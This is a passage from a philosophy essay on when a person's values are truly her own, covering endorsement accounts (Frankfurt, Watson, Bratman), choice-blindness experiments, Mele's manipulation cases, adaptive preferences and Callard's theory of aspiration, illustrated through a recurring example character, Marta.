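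Watson identifies a person's values with her judgments about what is good. She uses these values, which he calls her evaluational system, together with her factual beliefs to judge what is best to do. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since we would doubt that someone valued honesty if she never felt any inclination to be honest. Where they diverge, her evaluations represent her point of view, and a desire that overrides them keeps her from acting on what she most values.

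Michael Bratman bases his account on plans. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adult humans: they reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as agents who begin projects and later complete them. He gives the most importance to self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of his *Structures of Agency* explains why he thinks these policies represent where the person stands. On a view that goes back to John Locke, someone remains the same person over time because of psychological connections between her earlier and later selves. Plans supply many of these connections, so on Bratman's account Marta herself controls her desires when her policies control them.

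| What makes a desire her own | Her craving for cigarettes is hers if | Her wish for her former partner's ruin is hers if |
|---|---|---|
| A second-order volition | she wants the craving to move her | she wants her hatred to move her |
| A judgment of value | she thinks, when calm, that there is some good in smoking | she would defend his ruin, when calm, as a good thing |
| A standing policy | she has a policy of counting the pleasure as a reason to smoke | she has a policy of counting harm to him as a reason to act |

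### Smoking and spite

Marta smokes and wishes she did not want to. If, like most people in her position, she also wants the craving not to lead her to smoke, she is an unwilling addict. Frankfurt would say that the craving is not truly hers.

Watson would first ask whether a smoker would see giving up her cigarette after dinner as a loss. He points out that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. Someone who had never craved tobacco would find it incomprehensible to finish a fine dinner by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. But a smoker may think she would lose something worthwhile if her appetite for tobacco disappeared.

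Marta's opinion after dinner may be a poor guide, though. Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgment only while they last. Marta thinks the cigarette is worth it during the craving, but not before or after. A planner who wants to ignore her evening choices needs a reason that comes from her, and her regret the next morning would be one.

In *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, Gorman draws a similar distinction. Marta smokes out of weakness of will if, on reflection, she would give some weight to a reason for smoking other than stopping the craving, and compulsively if relief is the only reason to smoke. Gorman is interested in whether people are to blame for such acts, but the same distinction would help show whether Marta values smoking at all.

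On Bratman's view, if Marta has decided to give the pleasure of smoking no weight, and keeps to this on most days, then that policy determines where she stands, despite her lapses. If she only sighs about her habit, she has no policy against it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, objects that an unwilling addict can plan too. Marta might buy a carton every Friday, keep a spare lighter at work and book hotel rooms with balconies. These intentions are stable, but it would be odd to conclude that she stands for smoking. Bratman can reply that they are plans for getting cigarettes, which don't settle whether wanting one is a reason to smoke. He also accepts that people form some intentions against their better judgment and feel alienated from what they then do. This is a good reply, but it means that having plans is not enough, and that Marta must also be at peace with the policies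 behind them.

The accounts divide differently over Marta's spite. She does not regret wanting her former partner ruined, but the absence of regret is not a second-order volition. If she has never cared whether her hatred moves her to act, she is a wanton about it by Frankfurt's 1971 definition. If she wants it to move her, perhaps because she wants to stay angry long enough to testify against him, the hatred is hers. She need not have thought hard about it, since Frankfurt says some people are moved by nastiness when they want to be nasty, without forethought or effort. He also places no moral restrictions on second-order volitions, which can be capricious and irresponsible.

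Watson would ask whether Marta could defend his ruin in a calm moment. She might say that he deserves it, in which case she values it. But she might also say that it would do nobody any good and that she wants it anyway. In that case it isn't one of her values on Watson's 1975 account, although she is entirely comfortable with wanting it. Watson later saw this as a fault. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he granted that a person can fully embrace something she does not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, and do it without qualms.

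Frankfurt's verdict is more convincing here, provided that Marta does want her hatred to move her. In that case she endorses her spite but not her craving, and a planner who leaves the spite out of his calculations should admit that he is overruling a wish of hers.

### Why should the higher desire count for more?

Marta wants to smoke, but she also wants not to act on that desire. If the second desire is her own because she wants to have it, then she needs a third desire to make the second her own, a fourth to make the third her own, and so on.

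Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971 and answered that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels. For example, if someone wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise.

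Watson thinks this reply either fails or gives up the theory. Second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Suppose that years of her sister's nagging have left Marta with a desire not to be moved by her craving, and that she doesn't care whether this desire wins. She would then be a wanton about her second-order desire, and being second-order would not make it any more hers. If decisive commitment makes a desire one's own, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson adds that people usually ask what is worth doing and rarely ask which of their desires should move them. He is right about most decisions, though someone trying to give up smoking does have to ask which desire should move her.

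Watson's own account avoids the regress in another way. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left. This explains well why her values as a whole cannot be alien to her. It is less helpful about any particular value, since she might reject that one and still have others.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's attempts to solve the problem through decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction, and finds it questionable whether he succeeded. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no inclination to change how things are with her. This stops the regress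 because satisfaction is the absence of a certain kind of restlessness rather than a further desire that would itself need endorsement.

But a person can lack any inclination to change because she is depressed or exhausted. Marta might stop resisting her craving after her tenth failed attempt to quit, and even say that she would rather be a smoker than keep fighting. Frankfurt answered that the absence of restlessness must result from the person's appreciation of her own condition. This requirement rules out numbness, but it makes satisfaction depend on how she assesses herself, which is close to what Watson had proposed.

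Part of the dispute may rest on a misunderstanding. According to *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, critics have tended to object that Frankfurt's theory lacks normative foundations, and have often missed his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. If so, he needs to show only that the endorsed desire is more fully Marta's, and doesn't have to settle what authority it has.

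Frankfurt treated wholeheartedness as an ideal, but Feldman and Hazlett argue in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that some people are better off ambivalent. Whether or not wholeheartedness is good for people, it seems a poor test of which values are their own. It would give a woman torn between her work and her children a weaker claim to both values than someone who cared about only one, even though the conflict is painful because both matter to her.

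Bratman gives the clearest explanation of where the regress ends. On his account, a self-governing policy has authority because it holds a person's life together, so it doesn't need a higher policy to support it. The weakness of this answer is that a person can organize her life for decades around a policy she adopted to please a parent. The policy gives her life continuity, but she may still wonder whether she ever cared about it.

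### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, challenge the assumption that a person's reflective side is the best guide to who she is. In their most famous example, from Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is wrongly stealing from Jim's owner. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia, and usually treat it as a failing. Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing, for good reasons, against his mistaken judgment, and they think he deserves praise.

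Their explanation is that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an action are integrated into the agent's whole personality. Motives are well integrated if they are deep and conflict little with the agent's other deep beliefs and desires. By this standard, we can learn more about Huck from his sympathy for Jim than from the morality his neighbors taught him.

Suppose Marta stands by her hatred. Then she hears that her former partner is about to lose his apartment, finds herself phoning a cousin to get him a job, and afterwards calls herself a fool. All three endorsement accounts would treat the hatred as hers and the phone call as a lapse. But if she has helped people in trouble all her life, and the hatred dates from one bad year, her friends might reasonably say the phone call was more like her.

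Chandra Sripada has a more detailed theory of this kind, which Rudy-Hiller sets out in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. Sripada thinks a person's deep self consists of what she cares about. If she cares about something, she wants things for its sake, is committed to keeping that motivation alive, tends to judge the thing favorably, and feels joy or distress as it does well or badly. She need not endorse the care or even know she has it, and she can be wrong about what she cares about. Rudy-Hiller gives the example of someone who has kept kosher since childhood and suddenly realizes the rules mean nothing to her. If asked the day before, she might sincerely have said that they mattered.

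Huck is a bigger problem for Watson than for Frankfurt. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter that would give Jim away, then tears it up and decides he will go to hell instead. He still thinks he is doing wrong, but he now seems to want his loyalty to move him. That is enough for Frankfurt, who does not require second-order volitions to follow moral judgments. Watson would have to say that Huck's real values differ from the ones he professes. In the earlier episode, however, Huck finds that he can't turn Jim in and reproaches himself for it, so Frankfurt's account has the same difficulty as Watson's.

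Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. Arpaly has replied that her argument never depended on reading Twain correctly. Her reply is fair as long as someone like the Huck she describes could exist, and people like Marta, who phones her cousin, do not seem unusual.

A more important limitation is that Arpaly and Schroeder are writing about praise and blame. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks how far an action reflects well on the person who did it, which is not quite the question of whether a value is hers. Rudy-Hiller shows the difference by imagining a second Huck, who overcomes his sympathy and turns Jim in, following a judgment that reflects nothing he really cares about. This Huck is to blame, although his action doesn't express his deep self. The example counts against the theory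 that people are responsible only for what expresses their deep selves, but not against the claim about ownership. It even relies on that claim, since we are to suppose that Huck's true values are the ones he did not endorse.

Endorsement, then, does not seem necessary for a value to be someone's own. A procedure that corrects people's preferences by removing whatever they disown would remove Huck's sympathy for Jim as well as Harriet's sadistic desire.

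### When someone else supplies the endorsement

Endorsement may not be sufficient either. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the government conditions citizens from birth to like their lives. Watson, in his introduction to *Free Will*, asks whether these citizens might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He admits that the same objection applies to his own account, since conditioning could also instill judgments of value.

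Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on one light. But the other person caused only the craving, and the addict's delight in it was his own. Watson's objection concerns people in whom someone else caused both.

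Frankfurt answered that objection in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), writing that it is irrelevant how a person's identification with her motives came about. He later added that circumstances beyond our control shape us all. Marta's wish to be healthy presumably came from her parents, her doctors and the deaths she has seen, none of which she chose. If an endorsement with outside causes didn't count as a person's own, hardly anyone would have values of their own.

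Frankfurt's view is consistent, but it has uncomfortable results. Suppose a tobacco company secretly gives Marta a drug that ends her wish to quit and leaves her delighted to be a smoker. On this view, the craving that was not truly hers before the drug is now fully hers. Philosophers who find this unacceptable, often because of Alfred Mele's cases in which someone replaces another person's values overnight, add a condition about how a person acquired her values.

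### Surveys with the answers switched

Nobody has a drug like that, but psychologists can change what people believe they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice with the picture in front of them. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the switches at the time, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had not chosen.

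Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as government surveillance of e-mail.

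The experimenter then asked each person to read aloud and explain three of the answers. A slip of paper had covered part of the first page, and when the participant folded the page back, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the same statements with two of them reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

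Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversals when discussing principles, and almost half when discussing current issues. Even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, participants missed at least half the reversals in both groups, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

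Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of the participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of her original view at least once. Hall and colleagues left out answers at the neutral midpoint of the scale. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than the rest.

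Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no opinion about the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that some participants may have been showing reasonable flexibility about hard questions. People also have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in. If Marta found a note in her own handwriting that said "cancel the dentist", she would probably try to work out why she had written it before suspecting a forgery.

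### How long the changes last

Other experiments have found similar effects in politics. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' survey answers during a close Swedish election so that the answers seemed to support the opposing coalition, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". The researchers presented this openness as a good thing and acknowledge that the result might have differed if they had called people "wishy-washy".

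The edits can outlast the conversation. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that participants' political attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for the answers they supposedly held. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that the edits can also distort memory. When people were later asked to recall their original answers, they misremembered 68% of those with alterations they had failed to notice, in the direction of the alteration. They gave a different answer for only 19% of unaltered statements.

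The effect on later choices is less reliable. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote, unlike the Swedish election study. Participants were also less confident when they defended a switched answer, even if they hadn't noticed the switch, which suggests that their original opinion still influenced them somewhat. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains but that many questions remain open.

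These findings cast doubt on checking a corrected preference by asking the person to approve it. An economist might show Marta a form that gives life with her bad back a value of 0.57 and ask whether it reflects her view. She might agree, and even explain why, because she assumes that the number came from her. Asking her to justify it at length might then lead her to adopt the corrected value lastingly.

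These experiments are much weaker evidence against the accounts of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman, none of whom thought that a person endorses whatever she defends when a stranger asks. Someone who answers 9 on a survey may hold a strong opinion that has never affected anything she did. The experimenters did not try to persuade a man who had spent twenty years in the peace movement that he had always supported the army, or a mother that she had never cared about her children. That would presumably be much harder, because their memories, habits and friends would contradict the form. The experiments do not show how easily an editor could replace such a commitment, particularly an editor who worked slowly and altered the other records as well.

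Endorsement in the philosophers' sense is therefore harder to observe than a yes on a form. To find out whether Marta endorses the 0.57, the economist should tell her that the figure is his and how he arrived at it. He should also ask her about the operation again on another day, without showing her either number.

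## Values that are one's own because of how they arose

On a historical account, a value is a person's own only if she acquired or kept it in the right way. If a tobacco company secretly gave Marta a drug that made her delighted to be a smoker, Frankfurt would count her craving as her own, because he thought it irrelevant where the delight came from. On the historical account, the craving is not hers, however delighted she is.

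The right way for values to arise is hard to specify. Marta's parents also shaped her values, so a historical account has to explain what the company did wrong without implying that her parents did wrong too.

### Three conditions on a value's past

In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin accepted Frankfurt's idea that people must identify with their motives to be autonomous, and added a condition he called procedural independence. A person fails this condition if she came to identify with a motive through influences that undermine her ability to reflect, such as hypnosis, subliminal messages or manipulation. Dworkin allowed influences that improve this ability, such as a good education, and set no limits on what she may value. A nun who vows obedience can be autonomous if nobody tricked her into the vow or wore her down.

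Procedural independence rules out the company's drug but gives little help with less obvious influences. An adult who tells a girl that she can't study music might be undermining her judgment or just telling her the school's rules. It also isn't clear that the condition is about the past. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, lists Dworkin among the philosophers with nonhistorical views, and one could read the condition as requiring only that a person's ability to reflect is intact now.

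John Christman tried to let the person herself sort good influences from bad ones. Hawkins describes his original 1991 test in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*. If Marta was able to reflect while she was acquiring a value, it is hers only if she would not have resisted had she paid attention to what was happening. If the process kept her from reflecting, the value is hers only if she would not have resisted had she been able to reflect. In later work, Christman counts a value as hers only if she would not feel alienated from it now, after thinking hard about it in light of how it developed. This allows a value to be hers despite a bad history. If a cruel teacher frightened Marta into being punctual, she can condemn the teacher and still be glad that she is punctual.

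In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) doubts that the later test can deal with manipulation, because a person's reaction to her history depends on the mind she has now. For example, if the company told Marta about the drug, she might thank them.

Alfred Mele's rule depends on how a person acquired a value, not on her reaction to that process. Roughly, a value is not her own if it arose in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and is now "unsheddable", meaning that she can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much during the period in question. As Weimer explains, these capacities include assessing her values, revising them and identifying with new ones after informed reflection. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that she arranged herself. A teacher who gives Marta reasons to like music and a friend who takes her to concerts both work through her capacities, while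 the company's drug bypasses them.

A good history may not be enough to make a desire a person's own either. In another of Mele's examples, an addiction specialist named Alice decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so she can study the experience. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to end the craving at once, but can't. Weimer uses the case to argue that a person must also keep control over whether she goes on having a desire. Marta may have taken up smoking at nineteen, fully aware of the risks, but she now wants to lose the craving and can't. On this view, the craving is no longer hers in one important way, however it began.

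### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known argument for considering the past uses a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has thought carefully about her priorities for years and believes long days in the office would ruin a full and varied life.

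Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he acts without either woman's knowledge. He hires psychologists to find out why Ann is so productive, and they conclude that the cause is her unusual ranking of values. He then hires brainwashers, who install the same ranking in Beth and erase whatever competes with it.

Beth is surprised that she now enjoys her work so much and her social life so much less. She decides that she must have grown tired of her old life without noticing. When she reflects carefully on her values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, as Ann's do.

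The endorsement accounts can't distinguish the two women. Like Ann, Beth wants her love of work to move her, judges it good when she is calm, and has settled policies that support it. Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. If he is right, the difference must lie in how each woman came to have her values. Weimer notes that more reflection would not help Beth, because the brainwashers made the new values so central that she will usually judge the rest of her life by them and seldom judge the values themselves.

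The values that the brainwashers erase matter as much as those they install. Suppose Beth already valued a day of philosophy at 4 and a day with her friends at 6. They could get her into the office on Sundays by raising the 4 to 8 or by lowering the 6 to 0. If they only lower the 6, she acquired all her remaining values in the ordinary way, and checking them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But the dean would have taken over her life just as effectively. A historical account therefore has to consider how a person's values came to be ranked, as well as where each one came from. The same is true when a planner launders Marta's preferences, since a wish may come first on his list only because he deleted another.

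It is natural to say that the change happened to Beth, because she remembers her old life well enough to be surprised by it. We might instead think that the old Beth is gone and that the woman in the office is a new person with values of her own. Mele mentions this worry without pursuing it, and McKenna assumes that the manipulation is mild enough to leave the same person.

Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes a darker story that Mele told later. As a teenager, Sally saw that she was petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked until she had become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, psychologists erase her kind values and implant others, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbor, sees no good reason not to if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. While she sleeps, the psychologists undo the changes. Mele thinks that Sally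 is not responsible for the killing, partly because she had made herself into someone who would never have considered it.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, disagrees about a similar case, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, her action shows ill will, and the victim can reasonably resent it without knowing where the ill will came from. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* takes a middle position, that such a reversal may lessen blame but does not remove it.

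These replies make a stronger case about blame than about ownership. If Sally had only injured someone, that person might resent her and still think the malice was not really hers. But most of the evidence on both sides is how readers feel about very strange stories. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *Manipulated Agents* raises a general problem with using readers' intuitions to support definitions.

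### Instant adults and ordinary children

If a value needs a good history to be someone's own, a being without a history would seem to have no values of its own. *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals* (Mele, 2019) discusses "instant agents", who come into existence as adults with complete personalities, and "minutelings", who live for one minute. If a copy of Ann came into existence this morning by chance and went straight to the library, it would be odd to deny that her love of philosophy is her own, since nobody else has any claim to it.

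Mele's rule allows that the instant copy of Ann owns its values, because the copy had no capacities before this morning that could have been bypassed. Beth already had values and the ability to manage them, and the dean bypassed both. The copy is a much bigger problem for anyone who thinks that people must have *formed* their values to own them. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* suggests combining a historical requirement for developed agents with a nonhistorical theory for those just starting out, such as toddlers.

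Frankfurt's point that nobody chooses the circumstances that shape her might also seem to count against Mele's rule. McKenna sets out a related argument about free will. Someone manipulated into acting does not act freely. Manipulation does not differ in any relevant way from the ordinary causes that would determine everyone's behavior in a deterministic world. So nobody in such a world acts freely. If a parallel argument about ownership worked, neither Ann nor Beth would own her values.

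McKenna uses "soft-line reply" for the claim that manipulation differs in some relevant way from ordinary causes, and "hard-line reply" for the claim that the two are alike and the manipulated person is free anyway. He advises taking the hard line wherever possible. Critics can often rewrite a manipulation story to remove whatever difference a soft-line reply relies on, which makes the hard line more attractive.

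The soft line is fairly convincing on ownership, however. A small child has few settled values and little ability to assess them, so her parents have little to bypass. Most parents also help build the capacities their child will later use to question them. Copp (2007) observes in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without the influence of culture, family and friends we might have had no values at all.

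This reply works less well for an upbringing designed to prevent questions. Like the citizens of *Brave New World*, the members of the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* learn from childhood to want only what they can have. McKenna quotes Robert Kane, who denies that their wills are their own. Nobody erased their adult values overnight, so anyone who agrees with Kane needs a rule that excludes more than radical reversals.

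McKenna also argues that most of our values are unsheddable at any given moment. He could not, for example, stop caring about his wife's welfare right now. Being unable to shed a value is therefore weak evidence that it is not one's own. Mele's rule required bypassing as well as unsheddability, so it never implied that McKenna's love for his wife was not his own. According to Cyr, Mele has since left unsheddable values out of his proposed sufficient conditions for responsibility, partly because the term caused confusion.

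Beth's values might become hers with time. Suppose twenty years later she has written four books and most of her friends are philosophers. If a value must have a good origin to be hers, the passage of time alone can't make these values hers, because they still came from brainwashing. But her parents also gave her values before she could assess them, and she presumably dropped some of those and made others her own by living with them. She could do the same with the values the dean gave her. It would help if she learned what he did, read her old diaries, spent a summer with the friends she had neglected, and found that she still preferred her work. Her approval of the values would be only weak evidence that they are hers unless she had had real opportunities to lose them, rather than always judging her life by them.

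If someone then brainwashed her back into the old Beth without asking, he would bypass the capacities she has now. Even if he meant to undo what the dean did, he would be bypassing her capacities just as the dean had.

### Marta and the music

Adults told Marta that she could not study music, and she says she never wanted to, though nobody brainwashed her. Jon Elster examined cases like hers in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, an adaptive preference comes from an unconscious process that relieves the frustration of wanting what one can't have.

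He raised this as a problem for utilitarians. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, keeping them from him does not reduce his welfare. A town that had barred girls from music for a century could likewise point to their lack of interest as proof that it had done them no harm.

Elster contrasts unconscious adjustment with deliberate character planning, in which someone sees what she can't have and sets out to shape her desires accordingly. He thinks the results also tend to differ, because the fox thinks less of the grapes, whereas the planner learns to think more of the food within reach. If Marta decided at twelve that she would never get to play music and should devote herself to drawing, her love of drawing is partly her own achievement. But if she just found one day that music bored her, her boredom may be sour grapes.

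It may also be neither, since many people who have every opportunity to play an instrument don't want to. One clue is whether the preference changes back when the options do. If Marta signs up as soon as the town offers free lessons, her indifference was probably an adjustment. If she doesn't, we learn much less, because after fifty years an adjustment can be as stable as any other taste.

Christman's later test gives a clearer result. Marta might well be angry at the adults when she thinks about what they told her. But if she is angry about the ban and still comfortable with her indifference, then by this test the indifference is hers. That seems right, although it doesn't excuse the adults.

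Other philosophers judge adaptive preferences mainly by how they affect a person's life. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum assesses them against a list of central human capabilities, including health, bodily safety and education. She describes women in India who put up with violence or lower pay because they thought it was a woman's lot. She accepts some adjustment, though. Children who want to fly like birds are better off giving up the idea, and Nussbaum herself gave up her wish to be a great opera singer. Her list includes being able to make music if one chooses, so she would condemn the ban, but she would not mind if Marta turned down the lessons once they were really open to her.

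Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) examines preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions unfavorable to it, and that she would probably give up in better conditions. Khader denies that such preferences generally show a lack of autonomy. A woman who eats last to avoid a beating, for example, may be knowingly choosing the least bad option she has.

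These standards explain why a hungry wife's acceptance of her hunger is much more worrying than Marta's indifference to the cello, even if both women adapted in the same way. But the standards are about what is good for a person, and a preference that is bad for someone can still be fully her own.

Donald Bruckner argues in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. He separates them from the bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. It would be strange to distrust a preference just because it fits a person's options, as when someone who lives far from the sea takes up hiking instead of sailing. Elizabeth Barnes likewise warned in 2009 against dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. But Bruckner's test has trouble with the cases that led philosophers to consider a preference's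 history, because the adults who lowered Marta's hopes may also have lowered the standards she would now use to judge those hopes.

### Limited horizons

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner holds that a person's life goes well for her if she is authentically happy with it. Her satisfaction must be informed, meaning that further information would not change her assessment, and the values behind it must be autonomous, which depends on her history. He thought Christman's approach was the most promising account of autonomy. Sumner was responding to a passage by Amartya Sen about people, such as a dominated housewife, who have learned to take pleasure in "small mercies" because they have little hope of anything more.

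Hawkins argues that Sumner's conditions fail even in the case of the housewife. She imagines the housewife raised by loving parents in a culture that expects women to be subservient. Her parents forbid her to speak to neighbors who think differently, and send her to a school that teaches subservience every day and severely punishes girls who think for themselves. As an adult she is underfed, because men and boys eat first, and she is often lonely and sad.

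Christman asks whether the girl would have resisted this education if she had reflected on it. Hawkins thinks she might well not have, because she trusted her parents and teachers and nobody had taught her to be suspicious of one-sided lessons. The rest of us would resist because we already value open inquiry. More information might not help either, since if she learned how healthy and independent other women were, she might conclude that their lives were pleasant but still wrong.

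Learning where a value came from sometimes changes a person's mind. Hawkins describes Shakuntala, a character in Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), who lives in a home for Hindu widows in the 1930s. A young man tells her that the rules confining widows to poverty have no deep religious basis and exist to save families the expense of feeding a widow. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

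Hawkins's deeper objection concerns attitudes that nobody imposed. In Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, Quoyle adores a wife who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with her lovers. He thinks too little of himself to see how badly she treats him. Hawkins retells the story but leaves out the abuse Quoyle suffered as a child. In her version, he is born unusually sensitive to rejection, in a family that admires good looks and self-confidence. He adopts his parents' standards to please them, fails to meet them, and comes to despise himself.

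Quoyle's low opinion of himself grew out of his own temperament and an ordinary family, so it is hard to call inauthentic. It could also survive full information. Hawkins points out that talented people with low self-esteem can spend years in therapy and still feel worthless, despite successes that prove them wrong. So a Quoyle who knew everything might still advise himself to stay with his wife. Sumner could also require healthy self-esteem, but people would not agree on how much is healthy without first agreeing on which choices are good.

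Hawkins sees this as a problem for any theory on which a person's own outlook determines what is good for her. It is less of a problem for historical accounts of ownership, on which Quoyle's self-contempt can be his own and still be a terrible guide to his life. A friend who persuades him to leave is right to ignore his self-contempt, but would be wrong to claim that the real Quoyle thinks well of himself.

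### Restoring a wish she never had

Hawkins suspects that the housewife would appreciate a healthier, freer life if she were living it and held the values that go with it. But she can't now recognize this as a reason to leave. Marta may be in the same position with music.

Someone who offers to "restore" Marta's wish for music might mean several things. If she sang all day at seven, begged for a piano and later forgot about it, he could try to revive a wish she once had. If she never had the wish, he might mean the one she would have had if the adults had said nothing. But even then, she could have turned out many different ways. She might have had a patient teacher and played all her life, given up within a month because her brother played better, or never taken any interest. If he imagines adults who encouraged her, then the imagined girl's preference was also influenced by adults.

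He might only mean restoring the opportunity, as the town's free lessons would. Or he might intend to give her the wish itself, by hypnosis for example, because he thinks she should have had it all along. He would then be proposing to do to Marta roughly what the dean did to Beth, though the word "restoration" makes it sound as if he were returning something that had been taken from her.

The researcher is therefore right to count Marta among those who missed a chance, as long as he doesn't also record her as someone who wanted to play.

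### Becoming someone who loves music

Suppose Marta takes the lessons and comes to love music for its own sake. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that makes it hard to see how this change could be her own doing. If the new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what she was committed to and hasn't created anything. If it doesn't follow from them, it came to her by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring about the change herself.

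Callard tests the dilemma on a simple case. Someone values an end, E, and comes to value M because it is the means to E. She is only working out the consequences of valuing E. If she used to hate M, though, she could have given up E instead of embracing M, so something must explain her choice. If she cared about E more than she hated M, or if her other values decided the matter, she is still working out consequences. If nothing decided it, her choice was arbitrary, and she is lucky if it turns out well.

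Endorsement does not solve the problem. A person can't neutrally assess one of her own values while she holds it. She can ask whether someone with only her *other* values should hold it, but the answer applies to that other person. And if Marta concludes that she ought to value music, she has changed her opinion about what she ought to value, but she may still find concerts boring.

Callard's solution is aspiration, in which someone has an inkling of a value she does not yet fully grasp and works to grasp it. Marta hears a cellist in a church and suspects that she is missing something. She joins a class and tries to please her teacher. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out, and pinches herself to stay awake in the slow movement. People who already love music don't need to pinch themselves, so her behavior makes sense only if she is trying to become someone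 who loves it.

Most theories of self-change give authority to the earlier self. Joseph Raz, for example, compares taking up a goal to making a promise that one's later self has reason to keep. Callard instead gives authority to the later self, so the later Marta's appreciation of music is the standard for judging the earlier Marta's efforts. Marta's new value need not follow from anything she valued before, and the change is still hers because she worked to bring it about.

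Callard holds that Marta's present inklings and desires cause her to practice, and only the standard for judging them lies in the future, so the future does not cause the past. One could object that music itself guides Marta, with no need for a future self. Callard answers that pinching oneself is a response to music only as a step toward listening without pinching.

Aspiration also differs from recovering a lost wish. Callard discusses Jean Hampton's example of an investment banker who, as a teenager, had wanted to be a clown. His parents discouraged him, and years later he left Wall Street for clown school. He had very little to learn about what he wanted and only had to reclaim it, whereas Marta has no earlier wish to reclaim.

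Callard argues persuasively that people acquire values in this way, but we can't use her account to decide which of these changes to welcome. A cult recruit may also begin with an inkling, rely on mentors, fight her doubts and look up to the member she hopes to become. People who give up halfway also pose a puzzle, since the future self who was supposed to set the standard never exists.

The account explains the difference between Marta and Beth, who took no part in acquiring her love of philosophy. It also explains how other people can help without taking over. Although a doctor can cure a patient who knows no medicine, a teacher can't come to love music on Marta's behalf, so she has to take part. She relies on her teacher less as she improves.

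### Training a desire away

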